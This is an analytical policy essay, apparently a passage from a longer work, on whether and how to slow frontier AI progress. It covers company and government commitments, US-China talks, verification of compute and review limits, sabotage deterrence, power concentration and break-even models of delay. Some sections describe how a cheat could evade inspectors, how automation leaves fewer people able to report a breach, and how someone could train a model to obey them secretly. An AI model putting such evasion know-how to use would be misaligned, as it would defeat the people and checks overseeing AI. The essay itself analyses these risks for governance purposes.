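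Regulators could also publish guidance on what they would allow, which would help most with safety research and testing. It would help less with an agreement on speed, because the Justice Department can promise not to sue but can't stop customers from suing. The Defense Production Act could give the companies firmer protection. Under it, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and give participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. But the government normally uses that law to increase production, and using it to slow companies down would be a stretch.

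### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, responded to the September endorsements by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, it would show that they had only wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules bent to their own advantage. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they support safety talks under a different structure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's worry may be genuine but points out that his company was winning the race and preparing to go public.

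A common speed limit could help whoever is ahead. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If both then work at half speed, the second needs six months to reach the point where the first is now. A fixed wait at each capability checkpoint is more neutral, because the second company waits just as long when it gets there and stays three months behind. A limit that applies only to the most advanced models helps the companies that are behind, because they can keep working at full speed until they catch up.

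Rules can also protect big companies by imposing costs that small ones can't afford. A start-up with thirty employees could not make room for six evaluators, though Anthropic easily can. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports Anthropic's reply that its proposed rules would cover only developers whose models are capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. Amodei also opposes letting companies escape liability for harm by showing they complied with an AI law, a protection that a company trying to capture its regulator would normally want.

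In November, Anthropic did part of what Sacks had demanded. It adopted its 14-day wait and put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. At the current rate, six weeks is about a third of the time it takes for models' time horizon to double. The delay is a real setback, although it hurts a company in the lead less than it would hurt the others, and Anthropic could keep working on other research in the meantime.

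Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news, after dipping below their $83 issue price the week before. One morning's trading is limited evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors will immediately punish any company that slows down.

The leading companies may support a limit out of self-interest, which is a good reason not to let them write it or choose who checks compliance. A limit could still be a good idea, since companies can profit from a rule that also makes everyone safer.

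### What Congress could do

A law would solve several of these problems at once. Companies would not need to agree with each other, and sceptical companies would have to slow down along with the worried ones. The government has already held back frontier models. Nolan reports that in the two months before the July letter, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The administration did this with few published rules, and it restricted who could use the models, not how fast the companies could do research.

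Both companies had proposed legislation by then. OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June would turn recent and pending state laws into a federal framework (Khan, 2026). It appeared in the same week as a draft of the Great American AI Act from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, would require frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, the risk reports would be due at least every six months, and companies would have 15 days to report serious security incidents. Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one. Rules like these would help outsiders check whether companies were keeping to a limit on the pace of AI progress, but they would not set that limit.

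In August the Institute for Progress proposed incentives that would take effect once automated research crosses a risk threshold. These wouldn't need an agreement between companies either. A company that responds to a subsidy has made no deal with its competitors, so antitrust law is less of an obstacle. The money might also persuade a sceptical company, though the company could turn it down if it expected to earn more by racing. Someone would also have to notice in time that the threshold had been crossed, which seems difficult given METR's 16 weeks.

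Amodei went further in his November essay, which set out five principles he wants in a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days), and pacing of the frontier. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). That could become a serious point of dispute, because some supporters of a federal AI law want it mainly to replace state laws.

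Parekh notes that these proposals will reach a Congress in which Democrats control both houses from January 2027. That improves their chances, and the Obernolte and Trahan draft shows that some Republicans also want a federal law. But Trump would have to sign any bill unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto, and so far he has preferred to let the companies police themselves. A law on reporting and outside evaluation therefore looks more likely in 2027 than one that limits speed. It might still be a useful first step, since a speed limit can't work until outsiders can see how fast companies are going.

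### Said, promised and done

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence put Trump's preference in writing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. The one-page text provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only a start.

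The accord is the nearest the companies have come to a joint promise, and it concerns checking, not speed.

| Company | Said about pace | Promised | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed pacing and a law to require it | Embedded evaluators, then the accord | Let METR in, adopted a 14-day wait, delayed its next model |
| OpenAI | Endorsed the July letter; Altman backed pacing | The accord | Paused work after its own security incidents |
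| Google DeepMind | Hassabis backed the direction of Amodei's essay | The accord, through Google | No slowdown announced |
| SpaceXAI | Musk said Amodei was right | The accord, as xAI | No slowdown announced |
| Meta | Its chief scientist signed the July letter | The accord | No slowdown announced |

Each entry in the last column is one company's own decision, which it could reverse without breaking a promise to the others. So the fourth premise of the competitive objection, that nobody can rely on rivals to accept a limit together, still holds in practice. But the obstacles are more specific than the premise implies. The companies have not agreed on a number, most have no outsider in place who could confirm it, and their lawyers have good reason to stop them from discussing one.

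Anthropic waits 14 days when it acts alone, while Amodei would have the law make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition shortens the wait.

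## Whether states can agree, and who gains power

The US government's main objection to a slowdown is that a federal law could make every American company slow down but would not bind companies in China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

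### What the two governments have said

Donald Trump agrees that the United States has to stay ahead of China, but he also doubts the danger. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that after Amodei called for pacing, Trump dismissed the companies' concerns as a hoax and said robots would not take over the world. If China credibly agreed to slow down, Bessent's objection would lose much of its force but Trump's would not, because someone who sees no danger has little reason to want a slowdown even if everyone joins it.

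When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should work together against AI's security risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said at the same gathering that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. So in public, at least, China is keener than the United States on common rules. But Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks contains no offer to slow Chinese research, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that hold back the leader.

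The two governments have still kept talking. In May, their delegations in Beijing discussed how to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). About a week after saying that America couldn't pause, Bessent said he was open to discussing risks that both countries face (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). He then proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, though the talks left out American export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel later that month at a summit that produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

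In November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. He said this had nothing to do with competition, which may be why they could agree on it (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The dispute over chips, which has a lot to do with competition, was still unresolved when the meeting ended (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

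None of these steps limits how fast either country's AI research may go.

### Whether China would race anyway

In a March 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, disputed the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence and gets there first, and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk falls to 10%, and the world that follows is somewhere between one led by your country and one led by its rival.

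Suppose a country values a future that it leads at 1, extinction at 0 and a future that its rival leads at v, and that a world where nobody rushed is worth the average, (1 + v)/2. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5, while holding back is worth

0.9 × (1 + v)/2.

Holding back is then better if v is above about 0.11. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth only 0.4v, and the country does better by rushing too, even with just a 50% chance of getting there first. So each country wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

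Taken literally, Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead puts v close to zero. At that value, the United States should rush even if China holds back. Trump's view leads to the same choice, because if the risk of extinction is zero, rushing alone is worth 1 and holding back is worth less. Carlsmith grants that a country that doesn't believe in the danger may race regardless, just as one sceptical company can undermine a common pace. His warning is for governments that do believe in it. If they assume the other side will race, they will race too, and the assumption will come true.

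Nobody outside the Chinese government knows what numbers its leaders would put into this model, so Bessent's claim that China won't pause is a guess. Washington has not tested it by offering a joint slowdown.

### How far ahead the United States is

Bessent has put the American lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. These figures are fairly consistent, but estimates like Epoch's compare publicly available models. American companies have stronger models they haven't released, so the real gap may be larger.

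The gap in computing power looks much wider. According to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, the American market leader, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they build up their own chip supply, which he thinks is many years behind.

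Chinese companies can be years behind in chips but months behind in models because they can rent computing power abroad, which the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November, and find more efficient algorithms. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped completely, a country with 7% of its computing power could catch up in about two and a half years. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, it could take anywhere from one and a half to four and a half years. This is only a rough guide, since the 7% compares two sites, not two countries.

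### How long a lead would last

If the leader is L months of the rival's progress ahead and slows to a fraction g of the rival's pace, its lead shrinks by 1 − g months every month. The rival therefore draws level after

L/(1 − g)

months.

| Leader's pace, compared with the rival's | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
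| Half | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| A tenth | 3.3 months | 6.7 months | 13.3 months |
| Stopped | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

Judging by METR's figures for Anthropic, a strict review limit would at worst cut a frontier company's speed by about half. If Chinese companies advance as fast as American ones do now, a six-month American lead would then last a year.

A country that slows down alone can gain no more extra time for checking than its lead, whatever pace it picks. If it leads by six months and works at half its rival's pace, it takes 12 months to do six months' work. At a tenth of the pace, it takes 6.7 months to do about 20 days' work. In both cases it has gained six months by the time the rival catches up. Carlsmith calls using up a lead this way "burning a lead".

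A lead measured in months also shrinks when the rival speeds up. Suppose Chinese companies automated their research and became ten times as fast while American companies stayed at today's pace. The Chinese companies would make six months of today's progress in 18 days, and they would close a six-month American lead in 20 days, because the American companies would still be moving. They would first need models good enough to do the research and enough chips to run them, which is a reason to think the United States would automate research first. But this case is the main weakness of a limit that one country adopts alone, because that country gives up the most progress when automated research is fastest.

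Copying shortens a lead too. In distillation, a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. If distillation immediately cut the six-month lead by two months, the lead would last eight months at half pace instead of 12. Stealing a model's weights could immediately eliminate the lead in models, though not the lead in chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US government to help companies stop foreign rivals from distilling their models and to draw up security standards for protecting weights. A rival can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet, so if Chinese companies rely heavily on copying, slower American progress would slow them as well.

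The US lead may also affect whether China negotiates. Bessent said in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. If he is right, the United States would lose some bargaining power by slowing down unilaterally. But China could reason the same way and refuse limits until it has caught up.

### What Plan A asks of states

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, rivals would slow down together, so the leader would not have to use up its lead. The plan recommends a deal among all the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as quoted in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Several companies in several countries would keep developing AI slowly and openly until superintelligence arrived around 2040. The group suggests capping the computing power that American companies use for research, with broadly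 similar caps abroad.

Plan A would have companies publish nearly everything except model weights. Outsiders could then check the work, rival governments could see roughly how far each other's companies had got, and inspectors would have few secrets to leak. But the United States would give up whatever lead it has in algorithms, and any secret project could use the published methods. Carlsmith expects national security officials to resist such sharing, especially in the country that is ahead.

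Fourteen years is also a long time for such a deal to hold. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be fairly confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world, because building it takes so much computing power. He is much less hopeful about pauses lasting decades, since better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a cheat needs. If the eight-month halving continued until 2040, that number would fall about two-million-fold. Algorithmic progress would probably slow well before then, particularly if a deal limited experiments. Plan A also lets the legal frontier keep moving, so a cheat would have to overtake it and not just reach today's level. Even so, the limits on unmonitored chips would have to become much tighter over time.

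### What inspectors could see

Advanced chips are unusually easy to track. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as 120,000 American homes, so it needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. A cheat would have to get past all six. If each layer had an even chance of catching a breach, independently of the others, only one breach in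 64 would escape. Harack, Trager and colleagues are also fairly optimistic in their Oxford Martin School report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They think states could verify several kinds of AI agreement while protecting their secrets, although some kinds would need new equipment.

A review limit is much harder to verify than a cap on chips. Suppose a laboratory in China or the United States stopped reading the code its AI agents wrote. The building, the chips and the electricity bill would look the same as before, and the monitoring devices would record the same kinds of work. If only the three layers that rely on people were left, and each had the same even chance of catching a breach, one breach in eight would go undetected.

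Even that may be too hopeful, because automation reduces the number of people who could report a breach. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of telling an inspector. If 300 people know, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will. If AI agents do most of the work and only 30 people know, the chance falls to 26%.

Inspectors could instead test people's understanding, as in a comprehension audit, but then they would have to learn how the AI works. Carlsmith describes why this is a problem for any international body that approves the next step in AI development. A national regulator can read a company's secrets without passing them to a foreign rival. An international body would employ people from the rival countries, or people who might secretly work for them, so each government would expect its best methods to leak. A leak would also speed up any secret project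 that inspectors had missed.

States might avoid this problem by checking only each other's chips and leaving review to domestic regulators. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about regulation within a country, where governments already ban some kinds of dangerous research with reasonable success. The United States and China would each have to trust the other to enforce its own review limit, but a shared cap on computing power would reduce what either could gain by failing to enforce it.

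The equipment states would need to check each other's chips is still at an early stage. In August 2026, IFP was recommending that the US government and industry form a consortium to build prototypes and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. It also suggested using the existing talks with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. This would modestly extend what the two governments already discuss, without committing anyone to slowing down.

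### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states could restrain one another without a treaty. If one country seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by hacking a training run and, if that failed, bomb the data centre. Since every country would expect this, none would try for dominance. The paper calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep this deterrence stable, the paper recommends that states make clear what would provoke an attack and build data centres far from cities.

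Carlsmith sees a serious advantage in this arrangement because it grows out of existing rivalries and needs no central authority. But it looks dangerously unstable to him, partly because it stops working if a country learns to defend its data centres. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, adds that the threat works only if states can tell how close their rivals are to superintelligence, and that they may miss a real breakthrough or react to one that never happened.

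Sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence on this point. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which would be hard to miss, while a state that practised sabotage would have to strike before the harm occurred, on the basis of a guess. If it thought that falling under a rival's control would be ten times as bad as the conflict an attack might start, it would gain by attacking whenever it saw more than a 10% chance that the rival was about to succeed. Near that threshold, about nine in ten attacks would hit a project that was not about to succeed.

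Such a threat would also do little to enforce a review limit, because saboteurs look for dangerous capabilities, not for code that no one has reviewed. It might still help as a backstop. Carlsmith suggests that countries could agree to build their data centres in places vulnerable to attack, so that each could stop the other if the agreement collapsed.

Rivals might turn to sabotage whether or not anyone adopts it as a doctrine. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use one to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect gives its rivals a reason to strike first. Bessent's alternative, staying ahead at full speed, also carries this risk.

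### Power gained through restraint

Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could put too much power in too few hands. He is less concerned about ordinary regulation within a country. The US aviation regulator can ground an aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers compete under its rules. An AI regulator could work the same way.

The danger grows when restraint has to cross borders, because rival states have no neutral body they would trust to decide when AI development should stop and resume. Governments might merge their projects, or one country might gain enough military superiority to impose limits on everyone else. In both cases, whoever decides what AI others may build would also control the most powerful AI. Carlsmith discusses a strategy that Amodei outlined in 2024. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, use it for military superiority,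 and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that cooperate. The same coalition could enforce a slowdown, but Carlsmith remains uneasy about restraint that rests on one coalition's military dominance, even if the coalition is democratic. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that the United States and China would join voluntarily, which avoids that problem but requires far more trust.

Enforcement could itself be oppressive. Counting chips is intrusive, but Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret work on algorithms would be much more frightening. Enforcing a review limit across borders would require similar surveillance, because inspectors would have to find out what individual researchers had read and understood. This is another reason to leave such checks to national regulators.

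Restraint could also shift power towards authoritarian governments if democracies limited their own companies while other countries did not, if a joint slowdown gave lagging countries time to catch up, or if inspections revealed the leading country's methods. At worst, an authoritarian state could gain permanent military and economic dominance. Carlsmith criticises people concerned with AI safety for being too reluctant to admit this trade-off. He still supports trying for restraint, and notes that a freeze that kept every country in its present position would not shift power.

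### Power gained through racing

Fast automated research could also concentrate power, even without an international authority. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, one frontier company's existing computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of people. States, companies and branches of government can keep each other in check only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest.

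Anyone with secret or privileged access to the strongest models could, for example, use them to win over key officials. Over time, governments may also hand important functions to AI, and someone trying to seize power would then need fewer people to cooperate. IFP adds that a company that improves its internal models much faster than its public ones could gain an unusual advantage in hacking or persuasion. It cites United Fruit as a company that had less of an advantage, yet whose lobbying helped bring about a coup in Guatemala in the 1950s. IFP calls the risk speculative. Chan and colleagues also accept that AI may spread widely enough to keep any one group from getting far ahead.

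Unlike a cap on chips, a review limit keeps many people informed about the work. Someone who wanted to train a model to secretly obey them would have to deceive or recruit the staff who must understand how the company trains it. If AI agents did the research and nobody read it, a few accomplices might be enough.

That protection depends on who chooses the reviewers. A government that appointed them all would learn every company's methods, and it could approve its friends' models quickly and delay its critics'. The White House has already used this kind of power, holding back two of Anthropic's models with export controls. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, making their work transparent and giving their powers an expiry date. An expiry date would protect against abuse, but a rival state would then know how long it had to wait.

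## What slower progress would cost in lost benefits

The last step of the competitive objection is that a review limit either won't last or will do more harm than good. Even if every company and country kept to the limit, people would wait longer for the benefits of AI research. Amodei supports pacing but still feels strongly about this delay. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

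### What people would wait for

If AI research were limited, doctors, programmers and scientists could keep using existing models and would probably go on finding new uses for them for years. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that almost everyone who signed the July letter wants AI to spread this way but doesn't want superintelligence in 2027. He also distinguishes pausing development from withholding finished tools. He would let OpenAI release GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for defending computer systems, as long as nothing had gone wrong in its training.

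People would have to wait longer for benefits that only stronger models can provide, but a carefully drafted limit could exempt a lot of useful research. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found in *AI in Science* that scientists use specialised models, such as those that predict protein structures, about as much as they use coding assistants. Training a better protein model is not automated AI research, so there would be little reason to restrict it.

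The harm from delay might appear soonest in cyber-defence. Defenders want a better model than attackers have, and attackers can use models that anyone can download, which trail the best ones by some months. If a limit slowed the best models but not the downloadable ones, defenders would have less time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. But companies under a limit would also take longer to create new hacking abilities for others to copy.

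### Whether faster research brings faster benefits

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time into more research. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

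Checking AI output takes back some of the time that AI saves. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saving on checking its output. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. Hall also notes that drug discovery has not sped up the way mathematics has. A computer can check a proof, but researchers have to make a new protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system.

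OpenAI's figures sound more optimistic. In Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), *Science at the Frontier*, 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that the survey asked 250 people about an imaginary discovery that would take ten years without AI. The survey measures what scientists expect and gives little evidence of how much faster they have become.

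Fewer benefits are lost to slower AI progress when there is already a backlog of untested ideas. A laboratory that can test 50 ideas a year and gets 200 from AI would still run 50 tests if AI supplied only 100. It could still lose discoveries, because a better model might suggest better ideas. If one idea in five worked instead of one in ten, the same 50 tests would produce ten successes instead of five.

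Clinical trials also limit how much sooner faster research can get a drug to patients. If a drug takes four years of research and eight years of trials, AI that makes the research ten times as fast cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4. AI that makes it only five times as fast cuts the total to 8.8, so patients wait less than five months longer. But if the drug can't be designed without a particular model, delaying that model by a year delays the drug by a year. The survey is therefore a good reason to expect modest losses from slowing today's kind of AI. It is weaker evidence about a future AI that could run the laboratory or make some of the trials unnecessary.

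### A break-even calculation

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Imagine that a sufficiently advanced AI would immediately end all deaths if it worked, and would kill everyone if it didn't. Without a delay, the chance of disaster is p. A one-year delay lowers it to q, but a share m of people die while waiting. The share of people who can expect to survive is 1 − p without the delay and (1 − m)(1 − q) with it, so the delay saves lives if

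p − q > m(1 − q).

When the risk is small, this means a year's delay has to cut the chance of disaster by about 0.75 percentage points. On these assumptions, a two-week delay, the length Anthropic adopted in November, would lead to 2.4 million deaths and have to cut the risk by about 0.03 percentage points.

The threshold changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change to the assumptions | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
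|---|---|
| None | 0.75 points |
| The chance of disaster without a delay is 20% | 0.6 points |
| AI prevents only half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| A year's delay to AI delays cures by three months | 0.19 points |
| AI adds 20 years to an average of 40, counted in life-years | 0.25 points |
| Future people count for nine times as much as those alive now | 0.075 points |
| A disaster kills one person in ten | 7.5 points |

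Gradual benefits alone don't lower the threshold. If AI reduced deaths to zero over 20 years, delaying the whole schedule by a year would cause about 3 million extra deaths a year for 20 years, again a total of 62 million. The threshold would be lower if AI ultimately prevented fewer deaths, or if trials and hospitals would have delayed the cures anyway.

Counting life-years instead of lives makes no difference if AI ends ageing, because an 80-year-old who dies during the delay loses as long a future as a child does. If AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, someone who dies during the delay loses 20 years, while the average person would lose 60 in a disaster. The row on future people assumes they lose nothing from the delay itself.

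A delay also has to make AI safer, which waiting alone may not do. If the risk starts at 20% and a year of safety research cuts it by a tenth, the delay lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, well above the 0.6-point threshold. If the research cuts the risk by only a hundredth, the delay lowers it by 0.2 points and loses more lives than it saves. A review limit would probably do better than an idle pause, since people would spend the extra time checking the work, but nobody has measured how much safer a year of review makes AI.

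### The best time for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch a superintelligent AI if only the interests of people alive today count. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and a successful launch would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, whose death rate implies a life of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If a successful launch would add only 20 years, the threshold falls to one third.

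The 97% figure has very little bearing on a review limit, which would delay superintelligence without ruling it out. Bostrom's timing models are more relevant. In them, safety research gradually reduces the risk while people keep dying of other causes. If the starting risk is low, the best choice is usually to launch at once. Otherwise the best delay is typically less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and falls slowly. The best delay is shortest when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

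These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, to match an average of 40 years left to live. But most people die late in life, so only about 0.75% of the population dies in a year. The table uses the break-even formula to show how much the difference matters when the risk starts at 20%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.75% die each year |
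|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 5 months | 10.5 years |
| 50% | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The lower death rate is more realistic for a delay of a few years. Over several decades, the death rate of people alive now would rise as they aged, so Bostrom's figure would become more accurate. His models probably overestimate the loss from a review limit that delayed AI by a year or two.

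Other assumptions change the timing less. Bostrom finds that people should usually wait longer if they care less about distant years or value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. They should wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people do.

Bostrom also considers when a delay would be most useful. Until superintelligence is nearly ready, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have the actual system, he expects safety work to advance very quickly for weeks or months, fairly quickly for about a year, and much more slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

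A review limit would also slow the approach to superintelligence, and on this view that delay would come before extra time is most valuable. Amodei would presumably reply that current models are already similar enough to later ones to teach researchers a great deal. Saving the pause for the end is also risky, because a company with a nearly finished superintelligence would face more pressure from rivals than at any earlier time and might not manage to stop.

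In one respect, Bostrom's results favour a review limit over a pause of fixed length. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best policy is to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, rather than set a launch date in advance. A review limit adjusts similarly, allowing faster progress as people get better at checking.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom wrote in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that he would not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, but thought it might be one part of a more plausible view. He had planned a second analysis that gave weight to future generations, but left it for later. That analysis would probably favour longer delays, since he notes that, on such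 a view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction.

### What faster growth is worth

AI could also make people richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction that would justify. In his first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and carries a constant risk of killing everyone for each year that people use it. They should go on using it as long as

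risk per year × value of a year of life ≤ growth per year,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a person's yearly spending. Jones puts it at about six in the United States today. At a risk of 1% a year, the left side is 6% and people should use the AI. At 2%, it is 12% and they should not start.

If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, people should stop AI progress once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly spending. How soon that happens depends on how much they still gain from getting richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, they should continue for 40 years, by which time income has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% total chance of extinction. Jones says that his risk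 figures are made up, so the difference between the two cases matters more than the exact numbers.

In his second model, people face a one-time risk when they adopt the AI. If each doubling of income adds half as much to their well-being as the last, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. Even infinite income would justify a risk of only about 7%. But if AI also halved the death rate, they should accept 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra spending does.

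*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports the cautious half of this result. In one version of its model, the danger rises as AI makes people richer. If extra income quickly loses its value, people should tolerate very little of this danger, however fast the economy grows.

Jones compares using AI with never using it, and he notes that he leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer. His second model can still give a rough price for a one-year delay:

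| What the delay postpones | Cut in risk that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Faster growth, if each doubling of income adds the same wellbeing | 0.7 points |
| Faster growth, if each doubling adds half as much as the last | 0.2 points |
| The same growth as in the second row, and a halved death rate | 0.6 points |

For people in rich countries, delayed medicine is probably a stronger objection to limiting AI progress than delayed growth. People in poor countries have more to gain from growth, and Jones expects them to accept more risk for it.

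Tom Houlden added the option of pausing to Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. In the corrected results, a pause is worthwhile under some assumptions.

### Dangers that last longer when progress is slow

All these calculations treat the world without new AI as fairly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that it isn't, and that slower progress can leave people exposed to existing dangers for longer. In their basic model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The total danger over all future time is

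∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

so the danger from each level is its hazard rate divided by the speed at which people move past it. If a dangerous stage has a hazard rate of 0.5% a year and lasts 20 years, people have about a 10% chance of not surviving it. At half the speed it lasts 40 years, and the chance rises to 18%. If technology stopped advancing altogether, the hazard would never fall to zero, and a catastrophe would eventually become certain.

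Wealth strengthens the argument because richer people should be willing to spend more on safety. They can give up some income more easily, and they have better lives to protect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that danger can therefore rise at first and later fall, even if every new technology is riskier than the last. Faster growth would bring the safer period sooner.

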